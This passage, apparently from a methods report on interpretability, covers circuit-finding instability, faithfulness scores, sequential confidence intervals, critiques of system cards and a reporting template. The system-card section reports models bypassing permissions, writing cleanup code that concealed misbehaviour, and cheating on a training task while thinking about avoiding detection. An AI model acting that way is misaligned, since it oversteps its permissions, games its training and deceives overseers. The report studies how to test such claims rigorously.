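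New prompts of the same kind can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs. They trace part of the variation to how EAP-IG weighs the steps between two versions of a prompt. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the change and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. The rise changes the output by 4, but EAP-IG multiplies the whole rise by the average gradient and gets 1 × 2 = 2. A new method, CEAP, multiplies the rise in each half by the gradient in that half and gets 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4.

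CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and overlapped at least as much from one sample to the next. Some of the instability therefore came from the search method rather than the network. Researchers who report a circuit can rerun the search on fresh samples and state how much the resulting circuits overlap.

A better search didn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences that call for a singular or a plural verb, and found a separate circuit for each sentence. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and they overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In one case, when they patched a circuit that was supposed to encourage plural verbs into a different sentence, the model favoured singular ones. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone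 can find a complete circuit for it. A report should at least list the templates tested and limit its claim to them.

Scores for single prompts vary for a less worrying reason, which is that dividing by a number close to zero inflates them. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, and define unfaithfulness as the distance of this ratio from 1. If the full model's effect is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.6, the unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the full model's effect is 0.005 and the circuit's is 0.105, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the difference between the effects is still 0.1. On one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.267 and a larger one scored about 80. Such extremes mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, so researchers should report the difference between the effects next to the ratio.

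### Intervals for people who keep checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance and checks the results once. Most researchers instead check after 100 swaps, then after 200, and stop when the score seems good enough. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one of the intervals misses the true value is about 14%.

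Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and gives each trial a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over all those inputs and interventions. The simplest method then divides the permitted 5% error among every possible number of trials, so that the errors can never add up to more than 5%:

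δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), half-width = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of trials so far and δ is 0.05. The shares δₙ add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. After 1,000 trials, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either side of the average. It would extend 4.3 points if the researcher had fixed the number of trials at 1,000 in advance and looked at the results once.

A second method gives narrower intervals by imagining a gambler. For every candidate value m of the true average, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores will differ from m. If m is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore discard any m as soon as the gambler betting against it reaches $20. Suppose the gambler stakes half the money on each bet, so that a score of s multiplies it by 1 + 0.5(s − m). If every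 score is perfect (s = 1), the money grows by 25% per trial when m is 0.5 and passes $20 after 14 trials. When m is 0.9, the money grows by 5% per trial and passes $20 after 62 trials.

The betting method needs far fewer trials than the simple method when nearly all the trials give similar scores. Asiaee patched a 13-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small to show that it recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour. This took 1,875 trials with the simple method and 102 with the betting method.

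The method also lets a researcher target suspected failures without distorting the average. The inputs still have to be a random sample of the stated ones, but the researcher can try some interventions more often than the claim specifies and give those trials less weight. If swapping a certain unit makes up 1% of the stated interventions but 10% of the trials, each of those trials counts for a tenth as much. In Asiaee's experiments, this was no faster than plain random sampling. A sampler that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 trials to show that a score was below 70%, against 88 for random sampling, and 3,800 to show that another score was above 90%, against 1,217.

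Asiaee's results also show why a report has to state the test settings. One compressed version of a network that recognises handwritten digits matched the original in 98.4% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 55.9% when the chance was 50%. An interval around either number doesn't show how much the result depends on that setting.

A narrow interval also doesn't make a test relevant. Asiaee describes the method as dealing with estimation, not identification. Lin and Liu's assumptions address identification. The whole-layer swap on network B has no sampling error because it covers all 10,000 possible trials, but it still can't show whether the network adds or looks up stored answers.

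### System cards

Developers face the same choices when they publish system cards, which reach a larger audience. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, wrote about the company's system cards after their experiments on predicting the effects of prompt edits. They quote two typical claims, that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior".

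Both describe what the model believed, but the first is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it believed that doing so was illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and reading activations provides only suggestive evidence for it. Researchers also often take the reading after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues want such claims tested by changing the prompt or the activations, though they admit that changing only the suspected cause is hard.

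They also recommend separating what a reader could learn from the transcript from what only the tool revealed. They write that most case studies in system cards don't include this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a web page about one of these tools, has the same gap. In one of its brief examples, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the tool "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the transcript already showed the model trying to hide its cheating. A fuller account would include the judgement of someone who read only the transcript. It might also report what the model did when the prompt made clear that nobody would check its work.

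Cards can also be vague about what would have changed a verdict. In a biology test of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its higher biology threshold. The blogger Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have crossed it.

Mowshowitz objects more strongly to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't trigger a threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had compared its own measures with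 a sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's estimate could fall on either side of that figure. Readers would need to see both estimates together, with Anthropic's reason for preferring its own.

### A reporting template

A report on conflicting verdicts should therefore contain:

1. The claim, the inputs it covers, and whether it is causal.
2. Each test, with its variant and settings and the assumption it relies on. For an ablation this includes the replacement value, for a swap the alignment map, and for an alignment audit the tools and how often they find planted objectives.
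3. Every verdict, including failures and abandoned runs, with an interval and the results of any controls. If a tool read the activations, this item also says what the transcript showed without it.
4. Which choices the researchers made before they saw results, and which afterwards.
5. Which reading of the conflict they favour (different questions, an artefact or a mixed mechanism) and why.
6. What result would change their mind.

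Network A, which uses two identical hidden units to compare two numbers, is simple enough for a complete example. Suppose a tester claims that hidden unit 1 alone decides the answer. The counts below are invented but close to what 1,000 random trials would typically give.

The causal claim is that hidden unit 1 carries the variable "x is larger" and alone decides the answer. It covers randomly drawn pairs of whole numbers up to a million, but not special treatment of individual numbers, which a random sample would probably miss.

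All the replacement values are 0 or 1, which the units also take on real inputs. The tester ran five tests and checked the scores as they came in. The intervals therefore use Asiaee's simple method, with a fifth of the permitted error allotted to each test.

| Test | Expected if unit 1 alone decides | Expected if either unit can switch the answer to 1 | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
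| Accuracy after zero ablation of unit 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 90.1% to 100% |
| Accuracy after resample ablation of unit 1 | 50% | 75% | 75.3% | 65.4% to 85.2% |
| IIA, swapping unit 1 | 100% | 75% | 74.8% | 64.9% to 84.7% |
| IIA, swapping both units | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.1% to 100% |
| Accuracy after zero ablation of both units | 50% | 50% | 49.4% | 39.5% to 59.3% |

The tester chose the original claim and the three tests of unit 1 before seeing any results. The rival claim, that either unit can switch the answer to 1, came after those results, so its fit with the first three rows doesn't count as a successful prediction. The tester then added the last two tests and ran them on 1,000 new pairs. Both claims predict the same results for these two tests, so they show only that nothing outside the two units matters.

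Zero ablation suggests that unit 1 is irrelevant, and resample ablation suggests that it matters. The tester thinks they test different things, because zeroing the unit removes one of two copies of the signal, while resampling can insert a false copy. An artefact is unlikely because every inserted value is normal for the unit. The rival claim also makes the new prediction that swapping unit 1 fails only when x is larger in the base but not in the source. In a repeat on the new pairs, all 249 failures were of this kind. The tester therefore rejects the original claim in favour of the rival.

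This conclusion would change if the two units gave different outputs on some input, or if the answer were 1 with both units set to zero.

A developer who received only the IIA of 74.8% would have learned none of this.

### What the template costs

The example takes more than 300 words and a table to describe a network with two hidden units. System cards are already so long that even people who read them for a living skip parts. Mowshowitz admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skipped parts of a 319-page card. Researchers could put the claim, the table of verdicts and the favoured reading on one page and move the settings to an appendix. The failed tests belong on that page, because a reader who stops there would otherwise see only the passes.

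Exact numbers can also make a report look more certain than it is. The intervals in the example cover only sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the tester had used an irrelevant test or a bad alignment map. Likelihood ratios based on guessed error rates are worse, because a figure like 34% doesn't show that its inputs were guesses. A report that uses guessed rates should give the conclusion for a low and a high value of each, as the lender's testers could have done by reporting both 34% and 72%.

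The hardest problem is that researchers are tempted to choose the test after seeing the results. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each of five variants of a test, and the variants err independently. The false claim will pass at least one variant 67% of the time. If a true claim passes each variant 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for "at least one variant passed" is only about 1.5, but a reader who sees only the successful variant will use 4.5, the ratio for a single test chosen in advance.

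If researchers run five variants of a test and report only the one that passes, rerunning it on fresh inputs doesn't solve the problem. Fresh inputs guard against luck in the sample, but a variant that passes because of its replacement value will pass again on new sentences. The researchers need to report the other four variants, or commit to one variant beforehand in a dated plan that outsiders can see. Planning ahead is hard in exploratory work, where people often discover the right test only by exploring. They can still explore freely if they label those results as exploratory and let someone else choose the settings for the confirming test.
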